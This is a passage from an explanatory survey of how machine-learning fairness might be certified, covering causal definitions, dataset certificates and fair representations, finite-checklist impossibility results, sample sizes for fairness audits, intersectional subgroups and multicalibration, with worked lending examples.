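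Kusner and colleagues regard the path through department as fair if the choice was under the applicant's control. The researchers who first analysed the data in 1975 found no pattern of discrimination by admissions committees, and attributed the overall gap to biases in society. But the admissions table would look the same if women had avoided department A because its professors had a reputation for treating them badly. In that case, their choice would be a result of discrimination, and it would seem wrong to excuse the university on the basis of that choice.

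Ferrara (2026) proposes a test of whether a ranking still depends on a protected attribute after accounting for legitimate features. This extends the comparison within departments to systems whose workings an auditor can't see, but the auditor still has to decide which features are legitimate.

### Hidden causes at Berkeley

Even if choice of department is a fair path, equal admission rates within departments don't rule out discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues revive the statistician William Kruskal's objection that an unrecorded factor, such as technical skill, might influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose 80 of 100 female applicants to a department are well prepared, but only 50 of 100 male applicants are, because less-prepared women are more hesitant to apply than less-prepared men. If the department admits 50 of each, the rates are equal, but it must have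 rejected at least 30 well-prepared women, while it could have admitted every well-prepared man.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore tested whether the Berkeley data could have arisen without any direct effect of sex on admission, allowing for such hidden factors. For each department, they calculated the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and were admitted, calculated the same share for women, and kept the larger. They then did the same for applicants who were refused. Without a direct effect, the two larger shares can't add up to more than 1.

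The data passed easily. The largest total was about 0.32, for department C. The researchers conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these records, because passing shows only that an innocent explanation exists. The test also had no power to detect discrimination in these data. If all six departments had admitted every man and refused every woman, the largest total would have been only 0.44. The men and women who applied to a given department might have been entirely different kinds of people, so a hidden factor could in principle explain any admission rates. To reach a firmer conclusion, an investigator would need to know more about the applicants, such as their grades and test scores.

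### Whether anyone can change a person's race or sex

Some critics think these definitions rest on a meaningless question. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) summarises Lily Hu's argument about an experiment in which researchers sent employers the same résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. According to Phenomenal World (2019), people usually interpret any difference in callbacks as the direct effect of race, separate from the effect of qualifications. Hu objects that one can't change a person's race while holding everything else about them constant, because race shapes so much of their life.

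Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because the claim that unfairness is real depends on plausible causal chains. Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie" and quotes a remark that many statisticians who deny that race can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in saying that race doesn't affect test scores. That interest may be a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't answer the objection.

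*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions a more useful reply, which is to consider only what the decision-maker perceives. An experimenter can change the name on a résumé, and an employer can hide applicants' identities. This gives the direct path at Berkeley a clear meaning. It doesn't help with the path through department, because nobody can say which department a woman would have chosen as a man without deciding which parts of her upbringing to change. Hu's objection is therefore strongest against plain counterfactual fairness, which has to account for all of those effects.

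### The cost of causal definitions

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if everyone accepts the causal model. They imagine a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. In their diagram, race affects educational opportunities. Those opportunities affect test scores directly, for example through access to test preparation, and indirectly, by improving academic preparation. The college considers the direct effect unfair and doesn't want it to influence its decisions.

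They prove that the college must then admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 90% chance. Fairness requires that, if their race were different along the unfair path, their chance would still be 90% on average over the test scores they might then have had. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, the average can be 90% only if all of those scores give a 90% chance. The researchers assume that any score is possible after the change, so everyone in the other group has a 90% chance. The same reasoning in the other direction gives everyone in the first group a 90% chance too, so test scores can't affect admission. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

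"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" also proves a more general result covering both counterfactual and path-specific fairness. For almost every possible population, in the measure-theoretic sense, if a policy satisfies either definition, there is another policy that everyone who values graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causally fair policy tested produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than an available alternative. These policies could therefore harm the groups they were meant to protect.

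The proof that admission must be a lottery does not hold if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount. If that shift were 50 points, the college could satisfy path-specific fairness by setting one group's threshold 50 points lower. The red car example works for the same reason, since race adds exactly 2 to every driver's liking for red. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice. But Silva notes that no experiment can distinguish a uniform shift from one that varies between people in certain ways. The same data could therefore fit both a case where a useful admissions rule satisfies the definition and a case where nothing better than a lottery does.

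Silva, responding to other critics, also argues that counterfactual fairness should apply to predictions, and that a college can add other aims when it makes decisions, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. This could restore some diversity, but it wouldn't help the college choose better-prepared students if the fair prediction had to be the same for everyone. Someone could also reject graduation rates as a measure because they reflect an unfair world, but the loss of diversity would remain.

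### What a certificate would have to attach

A certificate of individual fairness would have to include the similarity measure and state who chose it and how it is scaled. Dwork and colleagues note that one can use such a measure to certify a classifier even if the measure relies on information the classifier never receives. For the lender, a certifier could check all 19,900 pairs of past applicants. The certificate would apply to the classifier rather than the dataset, because a table of features and labels doesn't assign anyone a chance of approval. Even if the file included loan officers' past decisions, a single yes or no would not show what chance of approval an applicant had.

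A causal certificate could cover the records, for instance by stating that group membership affected the labels only through acceptable paths. It would have to include the causal diagram and list the paths that count as fair and the hidden causes assumed to be absent. Certifying plain counterfactual fairness would usually require the causal model's equations as well, because the diagram alone doesn't determine what would have happened to a particular person. The certifier could also state how wrong the causal model would have to be to change the verdict, using tools like those Kilbertus developed.

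For the six Berkeley departments, a certifier could state that the records show no general pattern of bias against women, provided that choice of department is a fair path for gender to affect admission and that no unrecorded factor influenced both where people applied and whether they got in. Someone who believes that department A drove women away could dispute the first condition and reject the certificate while accepting every figure in the table.

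## Certifying a dataset for every model trained on it

Someone who publishes a dataset usually doesn't know who will train a model on it, how, or what the model will predict. The most useful certificate would therefore guarantee that every such model will be fair, even if the person who trains it wants to discriminate. Computer scientists have found ways to give a limited guarantee of this kind for independence, and have proved that broader versions are impossible.

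### Guessing the group from the features

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the 80% rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline on hiring. Decisions break the rule if one group's approval rate is at most 0.8 times the other's. The lender approves 20% of B and 50% of A, a ratio of 0.4, so its decisions break the rule. Feldman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no set of decisions based on a dataset's features could break the rule, whatever the decisions were meant to predict. A certifier could then check the dataset without seeing a company's algorithm.

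The idea is that if nobody can tell from the features which group a person belongs to, nobody can use the features to favour one group. This is measured with the balanced error rate, which averages the share of group A's members whom a guesser places in B and the share of group B's members whom it places in A. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect guesser scores 0. Always guessing the larger group also scores 0.5, so a guesser gains nothing from one group being bigger.

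Any classifier can be used to guess which group a person belongs to, by guessing A for everyone who gets a yes and B for everyone who gets a no. Used this way, the lender's classifier is wrong about the 50% of A it refuses and the 20% of B it approves, so its balanced error rate is 0.35. In general, the balanced error rate is (1 − gap)/2, where the gap is the difference between the two approval rates.

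This gives the threshold for the test. Let β be the share of group B that gets a yes. If the decisions break the 80% rule, A's approval rate is at least β/0.8 = 1.25β, so the gap is at least β/4. The classifier, used as a guesser, then has a balanced error rate of at most

(1 − β/4)/2 = 1/2 − β/8

So if even the best possible guesser has an error rate above this threshold, no classifier that approves a share β of group B can break the rule. For the lender, β is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.475. Guessing the group from the approval decision gives an error rate of only 0.35, which is below the threshold, so the data fail.

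Proving that a dataset fails is much easier than proving that it passes. One classifier that predicts group membership well enough is proof of failure, but to prove a pass the certifier has to know that no better classifier exists. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable, so Feldman and colleagues train a standard one to approximate it. If the certifier's classifier had an error rate of 0.48 and a better one could reach 0.40, the data would pass when they should fail. The test gets stricter as machine learning improves, because better methods can detect subtler traces of group membership.

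Feldman and colleagues tested 21 versions of each of three datasets: Adult, a set of German credit records, and the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion. They trained three kinds of classifier on each version. Apart from a few cases very close to the threshold, no version that passed the test led to a violation. This is good evidence about three ordinary kinds of classifier, but the certificate is supposed to cover every possible classifier.

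The test also depends on β, which the publisher of a dataset doesn't control. Suppose the best guesser has an error rate of 0.48, so no classifier can produce a gap above 4 percentage points. The data pass at β = 0.2. But a stricter lender might approve 5% of A and 1% of B, which is a gap of 4 points and a ratio of 0.2. The certificate therefore covers only classifiers that approve at least 20% of B, although Feldman and colleagues describe it as covering any classifier. As β falls towards zero, the threshold approaches 0.5 and almost no data can pass. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company under investigation could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

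### Repairing the features

When a dataset fails certification, Feldman and colleagues propose changing its features until they no longer reveal a person's group. In their invented example, women's scores on a test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives both groups an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, and the labels don't change.

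Computer scientists call a transformed version of the features, made to be passed on to whoever trains a model, a representation. If the lender repaired its scores in this way, breaking ties at random, the result would be:

| Repaired score | People in A | Repaid in A | People in B | Repaid in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

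Both groups now have the same distribution of scores, so any rule that uses only the repaired score satisfies independence. But among people with a repaired score of 0.5, 80% of those in A repaid, compared with 20% of those in B. If the lender approved everyone with a repaired score of at least 0.5, it would lend to 28 people in B who default, up from 4 before the repair. Feldman and colleagues also offer a partial repair, which keeps more of the original information by moving each value only part of the way.

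With several features, they repair each one separately, which can leave the group identifiable. Suppose a dataset has two yes-or-no features, and half of each group has a yes on each. In group A the two answers always match, and in group B they never do. Neither feature needs any repair, yet anyone who looks at both can identify the group without error. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that a feature that gives a malicious user no way to discriminate on its own can allow complete discrimination when combined with others that are equally harmless alone. They also prove that, for a user who only wants accurate predictions, deleting the same feature can make the results fairer or less fair, depending on which other features remain. A certifier therefore can't approve a dataset by checking each feature separately.

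### Certificates that someone can compute

Later researchers trained one neural network to produce representations while training a second to predict the group from them. They considered a representation safe if the second network failed, although a different model might still succeed. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which such methods significantly overestimated the fairness of their representations.

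Jovanović and colleagues avoid the search for the best guesser by limiting what the data user receives. A decision tree, which is a series of questions about the features, sorts applicants into a small number of cells, and the user learns only each person's cell. The best guess for anyone in a cell is then the group with the larger share of its members there. The certifier finds the largest approval gap any classifier could produce by adding up A's share minus B's over the cells where A's share is larger. The lender's two original scores work like two cells. The top one holds 50% of A and 20% of B, so no classifier that sees only these scores can produce an approval gap of more than 30 percentage points among these 200 people. For the repaired scores, the limit is zero.

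The full method adds a margin for sampling error, and on real datasets its limits were often close to the gaps that other methods showed in tests. Because it limits the difference between approval rates and not their ratio, it holds however many people the user approves. This is probably the nearest thing to a certificate for every model trained on a dataset. It covers independence for one population and users who have only the cells, so it would not cover a bank that matched the cells to its own customer files.

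### New applicants and new tasks

Lechner and colleagues prove that a certificate of this kind can't extend to every population. If a rule approves some people and refuses others, a branch of the bank could have applicants from one group whom the rule always approves and applicants from the other whom it always refuses. The approval gap there would be 100 points. With the repaired scores, this could happen at a branch where every applicant from A has 0.8 and every applicant from B has 0.2. Only a rule that treats everyone the same avoids a gap in every population, and a representation that allows only such rules is useless. They prove a similar result for separation.

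The proof allows any population, however unlikely. Lechner and colleagues argue that real populations do change, and give the example of a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, which a branch then uses with 80 and 37 applicants. The example is weaker than it looks, because a group's approval rate changes only if the mix of people within it changes, not just its size. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested a milder change in that mix. They trained a representation to hide group membership in data where both groups had the same base rate, then applied it to populations with increasingly unequal base rates. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions rose from 2 to 19 percentage points.

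A change of task causes trouble even if the population stays the same. Suppose a representation lets a user predict perfectly who will repay, and a second user wants to predict who will still live in the area in five years. Half of each group will, and this is unrelated to repayment. The second user could give a yes to exactly the people who will repay. Among those who stay, 50% of A and 32% of B would then get a yes, which violates separation for the second task. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the groups' base rates differ in at least one of two tasks, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both while guaranteeing that every classifier satisfies separation for both. (The tasks do have to differ by more than a reversal. A representation that reveals only who will repay is safe for predicting repayment and for predicting default.)

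This theorem is about protection from every possible user. If a user honestly tried to predict who would stay and did so perfectly, their predictions would satisfy separation.

*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) proves limits on seven measures, covering independence, separation and calibration, for tasks not specified in advance, provided the population doesn't shift. The limits depend on how well a user can guess the group from the representation and how well the representation predicts the outcome. The publisher can therefore give assurances about tasks for which the representation is informative, but can't know beforehand which tasks those will be. If base rates differ between groups, no representation can both hide the group completely and predict the outcome perfectly, so the limits can't all be as tight as one would like.

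### Why a finite checklist leaves something out

Testing more criteria would not let a certifier establish that two groups' data have the same distribution. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite number of criteria is enough.

The difference between the groups is like an arrow, and each fairness criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If the arrow points straight up, someone who measures only how far it extends north and east will get zero both times and conclude that there is no arrow. In ordinary space, adding a vertical measurement would be enough to detect any arrow. But data that can take infinitely many values need infinitely many directions, so after any finite list of measurements, an arrow could still point in a direction that none of them detects.

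Incomes give a concrete case:

| Income | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $40,000 | 50% | 0% |
| $60,000 | 25% | 50% |

The average is $40,000 in both groups, so a criterion that compares averages finds no difference, but one that compares the shares who earn more than $50,000 does. With more income levels, two groups could pass both checks and still differ. In general, m checks give m equations, and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% gives one more. With m + 2 income levels, there are more unknowns than equations, so it is always possible to move people between levels without changing the result of any check.

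In symbols, a criterion compares the average of some function c of the features X, and

average of c(X) in A − average of c(X) in B = ⟨v, δ⟩

Here δ is the arrow, v is the criterion's direction, and ⟨v, δ⟩ is their dot product, which is zero when the two are at right angles. If the dataset satisfies all m criteria on a checklist, δ is at right angles to each of their directions. If the groups' distributions also differ, δ isn't zero. The criterion with direction v = δ/‖δ‖ is then at right angles to every criterion on the checklist, and the dataset violates it by ‖δ‖, the length of the arrow.

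The theorem applies only to data with infinitely many possible values. The lender's original score has only two, so comparing the share of each group that scores 0.8 is enough to certify that the distributions are equal. With k values, it takes k − 1 comparisons. Sorting people into a few cells therefore makes a certificate possible, because the publisher has discarded all the other ways the groups might differ.

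A good checklist can also catch most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola tested this by comparing men and women in Adult, Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and white and non-white people in survey data about incomes in California. They chose the criteria in order of how much the data vary in each direction. Reducing the arrow's squared length to 10% of its original value took 12 criteria on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the California data. Reducing it to 1% took 29 criteria on Adult, but on the other two datasets a remainder that small was indistinguishable from noise.

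The number of checks needed depends heavily on their order. When the researchers compared the averages of the Adult dataset's features one at a time, they needed 34 comparisons to get down to 10% in column order, but only 4 when they started with the largest difference.

### Whether fairness means equal distributions

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the groups' data may differ in a way that a finite checklist misses. They conclude that satisfying such a checklist "cannot certify that an algorithm is fair", but this follows only if fairness requires the groups to have equal distributions, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

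In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms have different mixes of coins, so their distributions differ and the theorem guarantees that some criterion fails. If Hedden is right that the coin predictor is perfectly fair, this failure does not show unfairness. The undetected difference could also be irrelevant to the decision. If the lender's file recorded shoe sizes and people in A had larger feet, a criterion that compares shoe sizes would be violated even if the lender's model ignored shoe size. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

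Equal distributions of features aren't enough for fairness either. Suppose half of group A and half of group B live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south. In A, only the people in the north repay their loans, while in B, only the people in the south do. A lender that sees only the address and approves everyone in the north will approve half of each group, but it will approve everyone in A who would repay and nobody in B who would. Shen and colleagues call it a common misunderstanding that a representation without group information makes predictions fair by every definition. Matsui Smola and Smola address such cases by applying their theorem separately to the features of people who share an outcome, and to features and outcomes together.

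Passing a checklist certifies only the criteria on it and whatever follows from them. A certifier can still state, for example, that approval rates are within 5 points of each other. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite number of checks can certify a limited family of criteria, such as every comparison that is a weighted sum of the average features. They add that individual and causal definitions of fairness fall outside their framework.

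### The cost of hiding the group

The conflict between independence and separation applies to representations as well as to scores, so when base rates differ, a representation that satisfies both exactly is useless for predicting the outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much information a representation can keep if it satisfies them only approximately. For yes-or-no decisions, the bound is

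|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ)/|p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>|

The left side is the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group, which measures how well the decisions distinguish good payers from defaulters. On the right side, ε is the gap in approval rates, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

The lender's base rates differ by 0.18. If it limited ε + ρ to 0.05, its approval rate for good payers could be at most 28 percentage points higher than its rate for defaulters. With its current classifier, that difference is 60 points in A and 44 in B. The equal-error decisions described earlier lie exactly on the bound, with a difference of 40.5 points and a gap of 7.3 points between the groups' approval rates. Once ε + ρ reaches 0.18, even perfect prediction satisfies the bound, so it no longer restricts the lender.

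On the same three datasets, Matsui Smola and Smola compared this bound with three common methods for learning fair representations. Every result stayed within the bound, but they point out that this follows from algebra and is not evidence for the theorem. More usefully, most results fell well short of the bound, so these methods gave up more predictive power than they had to. The researchers also computed the best possible decision rules directly. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, making error rates exactly equal did not reduce predictive power in the group whose outcomes were harder to predict. They disclose that they chose how to average the test results after seeing the figures. With the alternative, their check on whether the best rules reach the bound gives p = 0.045 on Adult and COMPAS, so the match there is less secure.

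Parikh and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found that hiding the group can create a bias that wasn't there before. They compared ordinary models with two kinds of representation. One hides the group among all people, which aims at independence. The other hides it among people with the same outcome, which aims at separation. To make the problem harder, they first removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. The gaps in error rates, in percentage points, were:

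| Dataset | Ordinary model | Group hidden overall | Group hidden within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Chest X-rays, edema | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

On the Dutch data, hiding the group overall cut the gap in positive predictions from 30 points to 1, but raised the gap in error rates from 5 to 31. The model also became much less accurate, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 71% of the time, down from 90%. But the error gap shrank on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. The base-rate gaps were partly artificial, and no method removed all information about the group.

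Hiding the group within each outcome worked better on almost every dataset and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The exception was Communities and Crime, which had fewer than 80 rows in one of the categories. But this method needs the outcome labels, so the publisher has to know the task in advance. The same is true of Jovanović and colleagues' certificate if they extend it from approval rates to error rates.

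### Text corpora and general-purpose models

The publisher's problem is most extreme for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, and people use them to screen résumés, draft emails, write software and do much else that nobody listed beforehand. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no such model can meet the standard definitions of fairness across all its uses.

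Part of their argument is that a collection of web pages, unlike the lender's file, doesn't have a row for each person with a label in it. One page may mention a dozen people and the next may mention none, so there is no base rate to compare between groups and no obvious population that the collection ought to represent. A certifier could still count patterns in the text, such as how often "nurse" appears near "she", but the counts would not show how a model trained on that text treats loan applicants.

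Deleting references to groups does not solve the problem. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without "Portugal", the reader can't work out that Alice speaks the language of Brazil, so the sentence no longer makes sense. Deletion also leaves clues in writing style, and language models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from posts that don't state them.

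Different uses also call for different treatment of the same information. A lender may want a model that ignores sex, while a doctor needs one that accounts for pregnancy. Removing everything that could be sensitive in any use would leave a dataset of little value for most uses. Anthis and colleagues add that fairness guarantees for individual models don't carry over when developers combine them. Suppose two models each pass half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job. If the employer requires a pass from both, and the models pass the same men but different women, half of the men and none of the women get through.

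These arguments give strong reasons to doubt that a general certificate is possible, but they don't prove it impossible. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that a new definition made for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems. Their claim that the group criteria can't be met together in real settings, even approximately, is too broad, because Bell and colleagues found near-solutions when base rates were close. A language model used for a single classification task can also be tested like any other classifier. The lender could ask one to approve or refuse its 200 past applicants and fill in the same two-by-two table as before, but it couldn't assume that the result would hold if the model screened résumés.

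Some methods do carry over from one use to another. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trains a second model to score a language model's reasoning for fairness, so that the final decision gives less weight to reasoning that seems biased. Without any adjustment for the task, this method narrowed the gaps between groups on three tasks and for four protected attributes, with no loss of accuracy. This is evidence that not every use needs its own remedy from scratch, but it covers only three tasks, and narrower gaps don't guarantee that a model is free of bias.

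Even within one area of use, the result of a test can depend on how the tester words the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write about men and women who were Christian or Muslim and worked in four occupations. They used four kinds of request, with several wordings of each, and counted how often stereotyped words appeared. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, and below 5% for all four when it wrote a memo for a personnel department. An auditor who flags anything above 5% could therefore fail or pass the model, depending on which request they chose. Both verdicts concern how common stereotypes are, rather than the differences between groups, which were at most 6 percentage points taken over all the requests.

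Vladimirova and colleagues found that developers' own reports rarely give enough detail to compare one model with another. For example, the GPT-5 report mentions a test on a standard set of questions about stereotypes, while the DeepSeek 3 report has little or no discussion of bias. The researchers propose a "Fairness Card" that lists the prompts, the groups compared, how the answers were scored and the exact version of the system.

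The card would also record how the audit handled refusals. Many audits discard them as missing data, although some models refuse requests about certain groups more often than requests about others. Such a model could look fair in the remaining answers while giving some people fewer answers. Refusals often come from a safety filter that the developer adds to the model, so changing the filter can change an audit's result even if the model and its training data stay the same.

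## What a test on a finite sample can show

Suppose the lender and a certifier agree to compare false positive rates, and every repayment label is correct. A full count then settles any claim about the 200 people in the file. But the lender will use its model on other people, and the file supports a claim about them only if the 200 are a random sample of the applicants the model will score. Even then, a different sample of 200 would have given somewhat different rates.

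### The uncertainty in the lender's gap

The false positive rate is 10/50 = 20% in group A and 4/68 ≈ 5.9% in group B, a gap of 14.1 percentage points. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate like this and the true value, is

√(0.20 × 0.80/50 + 0.059 × 0.941/68) ≈ 0.063

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 2 to 27 points. About 95% of samples give an interval that contains the true gap, though that figure is rough here because B's rate depends on only four people. The lender probably does have a gap, but the file can't show whether it is trivial or large.

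The relevant sample is only the 118 people who defaulted. If both rates are near 20%, estimating the gap to within 5 points takes

1.96² × (0.16 + 0.16)/0.05² ≈ 490

defaulters in each group. Half of A and about two thirds of B default, so the lender would need about 1,700 applicants. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for other rates and for dividing a sample between groups. The best division is sometimes unequal. By their rule, the lender should draw about two thirds of its sample from A, where the false positive rate is harder to estimate precisely. The required sample size also depends on the fairness criterion. In their example with US income data, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing rates of positive predictions.

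### Showing that a gap is small

Among the people the lender approved, 80% repaid in both groups, so the measured gap in positive predictive value is zero. But the sample includes only 50 approved people in A and 20 in B, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −21 to 21 percentage points. A significance test, which measures how surprising the data would be if the true gap were zero, detects no gap. If the true rates were 80% and 70%, it would still detect no gap in more than four samples out of five. Smaller samples make a real gap harder to detect, so a lender could improve its chance of passing by submitting data on fewer people.

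A bigger sample doesn't prove equality either. At any sample size, a small enough true gap produces almost the same data as no gap, so the interval narrows but never becomes a single point. With enough data, a significance test also detects gaps too small to matter. If 100,000 people in each group defaulted and the false positive rates were 20.0% and 19.5%, the interval for the gap would run from 0.15 to 0.85 points. The test would reject equality, although the gap is well within any tolerance discussed so far.

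Most existing fairness tests presume a gap of exactly zero, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026). Adding a tolerance doesn't make a test suitable for certification if it still presumes fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test that presumes the gap is within tolerance and looks for evidence against this. That is reasonable for an auditor trying to prove a model unfair, but certification requires showing that the model is fair, and a small sample will rarely contradict the presumption.

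*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation for showing that two products have nearly the same effect. The test presumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance and requires evidence that it is smaller. A model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap is within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval is outside. A model whose true gap is exactly at the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing. If the interval is only partly within the tolerance, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

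The 90% interval for the lender's gap in false positive rates runs from 3.7 to 24.5 points, so the verdict depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 3 points | Fail |
| 5 or 10 points | Insufficient information |
| 25 points | Pass |

A lender could pick its tolerance after seeing the interval, so Huang and Hooker want every such choice fixed beforehand. Some companies already work this way. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's test of its own system for reviewing requests for medical treatment. The company set a tolerance of 5 points in advance and reported no meaningful disparity only where the whole 95% interval fell within that tolerance.

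Passing takes far more data than estimating. For an 80% chance of passing, with rates near 20%, Huang and Hooker's formula implies that the number of defaulters in each group must be about

(0.16 + 0.16) × (1.645 + 0.84)²/(tolerance − true gap)²

With a tolerance of 5 points, the formula gives a required sample size of about 2,200 if the true gap is 2 points and 20,000 if it is 4. If the true gap is zero, it gives about 790, but the lender would need about 1,100 because the interval can then extend past the tolerance in either direction.

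These figures use a bell-curve approximation. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that doesn't need this approximation. Under that guarantee, the lender would need about 4,060 people with each outcome in each group to certify with 95% confidence that both error rates differ between groups by no more than 5 points, even if it measured no gap.

The interval also has to be calculated with the right formula. Huang and Hooker reanalysed car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois to see whether any pricing factor was acting as a proxy for race. They compared each factor's estimated effect on price with and without race in the analysis. Both estimates come from the same prices, but the usual formula treats them as independent and so overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. Huang and Hooker flagged none of the companies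 with that formula and 16 with a corrected one. They present this result as an illustration and not as a finding about any insurer, because the quotes were for a single driver profile and "race" meant whether most residents of a zip code were non-white.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, and still treat Black women very differently from white women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example, a classifier that says yes only to Black men and white women. If the four combinations are equally common, the approval rates are:

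| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A certifier who checked only the margins of this table would find perfect independence. Real models show milder versions of the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reports experiments on four real datasets in which classifiers trained to be fair for each attribute separately were still substantially unfair to some groups defined by combinations of attributes.

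Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. A sample with 490 defaulters in each combination would need more than 500,000 defaulters in total, even if they were spread evenly. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treated everyone alike and a certifier ran a separate significance test on each combination at the 5% level, about 51 would look unfair by chance.

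Some groups are too small for a test to detect discrimination, however badly a model treats them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a resolution limit. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals before their test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% overall, the test can't detect a disadvantage even when all ten are refused, since that would happen by chance about a third of the time. The group would need at least 35 members, all refused.

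Dividing a credit dataset by just a few attributes can leave subgroups too small for a reliable test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides a Taiwanese credit dataset by sex, education, marital status and age. The half of its 30,000 rows used for training formed about 285 subgroups, each with an average of about 12 people who had the positive label. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a gap of 15 points and detected it in about 9% of runs when they had 5 people to measure it on, and in about 95% when they had 120. They recommend treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved. A certifier could then collect more data, pool similar groups, or examine how the model reaches its decisions.

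Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by giving them less weight. Their criterion is

(group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. This makes the statistics manageable, but a model could refuse every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population while approving half of everyone else, and still pass at γ = 0.01. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the dilemma: estimates for tiny groups become meaningless, but lowering the standard of fairness to make estimation possible is morally inadequate.

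Even with unlimited data, a certifier may not be able to search all the groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve in every case. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find such groups. The researchers used one on data about 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, mostly racial statistics, and trained models to predict which communities had high violent crime. Their fairest useful model had no measured unfairness and was wrong about 21% of the time, compared with about 12% for a less fair model and 30% for always predicting low crime. They measured these results on the training data. Finding a badly treated group proves that one exists, but a search that finds none may have missed one that a better search would find.

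### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a partial remedy called multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The collection might contain every group that one can define by combining four features. For each group G and score v, apart from a small fraction of each group's members,

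|average outcome of people in G with score v − v| ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. This rules out some of the abuses that ordinary calibration allows. In the earlier example, the lender gave everyone in B a score of 0.32 and stayed calibrated. If the collection includes the 20 people in B whom the original model scored at 0.8, the lender now fails, because 80% of them repaid.

A developer can start with any set of scores, search for a group in which the people given a particular score have an average outcome that differs from that score, correct their scores, and repeat until the search finds no more such cases. Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process ends, and multicalibration barely reduces accuracy.

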